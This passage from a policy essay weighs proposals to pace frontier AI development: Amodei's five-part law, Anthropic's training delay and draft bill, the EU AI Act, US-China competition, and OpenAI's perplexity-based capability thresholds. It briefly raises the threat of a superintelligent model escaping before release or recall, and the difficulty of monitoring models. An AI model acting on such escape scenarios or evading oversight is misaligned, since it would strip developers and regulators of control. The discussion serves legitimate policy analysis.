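On November 30, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and a pace of development tied to safety. Regulators could block a model's training and internal use, as well as its release, if they considered the risk unacceptable, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The power to block training and internal use matters because a superintelligence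 might escape before release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successors.

Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period on its own. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and says that no incident prompted this. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reported that the delay could last longer if the company's safeguards do not improve enough. Because of that condition, the delay fits the logic of the burden of proof better than OpenAI's earlier pauses did, although Anthropic alone decides how much improvement is enough.

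Amodei rejects a complete halt because he believes people can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That puts the burden of proof on people who doubt it can be done safely. The blogger thezvi fairly complains, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts careful work can make the risk acceptably small without really arguing for it. If the burden of proof should depend on the stakes, that claim needs evidence most.

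### When the government has to prove the danger

In June 2026, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they carry passengers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge for one.

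The bill sets a modest threshold for the size of the harm but a demanding one for the evidence. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will kill everyone at some unknown time amounts to 8 million expected deaths, yet a judge might not consider it imminent. The bill would therefore be more useful against a known, immediate danger than against the hidden flaws most important to the tail-risk argument. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

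Requiring a judge also helps protect against officials misusing a power to block models. In February the Trump administration barred Anthropic from the Pentagon, and in June the government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Whatever the merits of those decisions, a developer in a dispute with the government has reason to want an independent court involved.

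The EU AI Act lies in between. As Koessler and colleagues explain, it treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as a possible systemic risk. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can later ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine them if they refuse. These powers may be enough if people can still recall the model, but they would come too late if it had already escaped.

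### Competition, power and measurement

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump has rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei shares part of this worry. Mathur reports that Amodei estimates leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. A six-week delay fits within that lead over China, but the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain may not, unless China also slows down or export controls widen the gap. China's state-run *Global Times* has already described his plan as an attempt to protect an American monopoly.

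Because countries compete, one country's restraint may fail to reduce the danger from superintelligence. That is a good reason to seek agreements that bind both sides, but it is not evidence that superintelligence is safe, and it does little to justify training every model as fast as possible.

Opponents also fear that safety rules would concentrate power. A large company can hire hundreds of people to prepare a safety case, while a small one may have to leave the field. A government that decides who may train advanced models also gains great influence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition helps prevent such concentration. It still proposes shared standards, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but they would not limit the power of the regulator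 or of the few companies that build those models.

The hardest practical objection concerns the thresholds. OpenAI wants developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient each time their models cross a new level of capability, and would start with proof that people can monitor the model. It favours defining the levels by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

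OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the numbers are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing the threshold. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Evaluators inside each company could get around this secrecy by running the same test on the same text, but they would still need another way to measure what a model can do when it has a long time to think.
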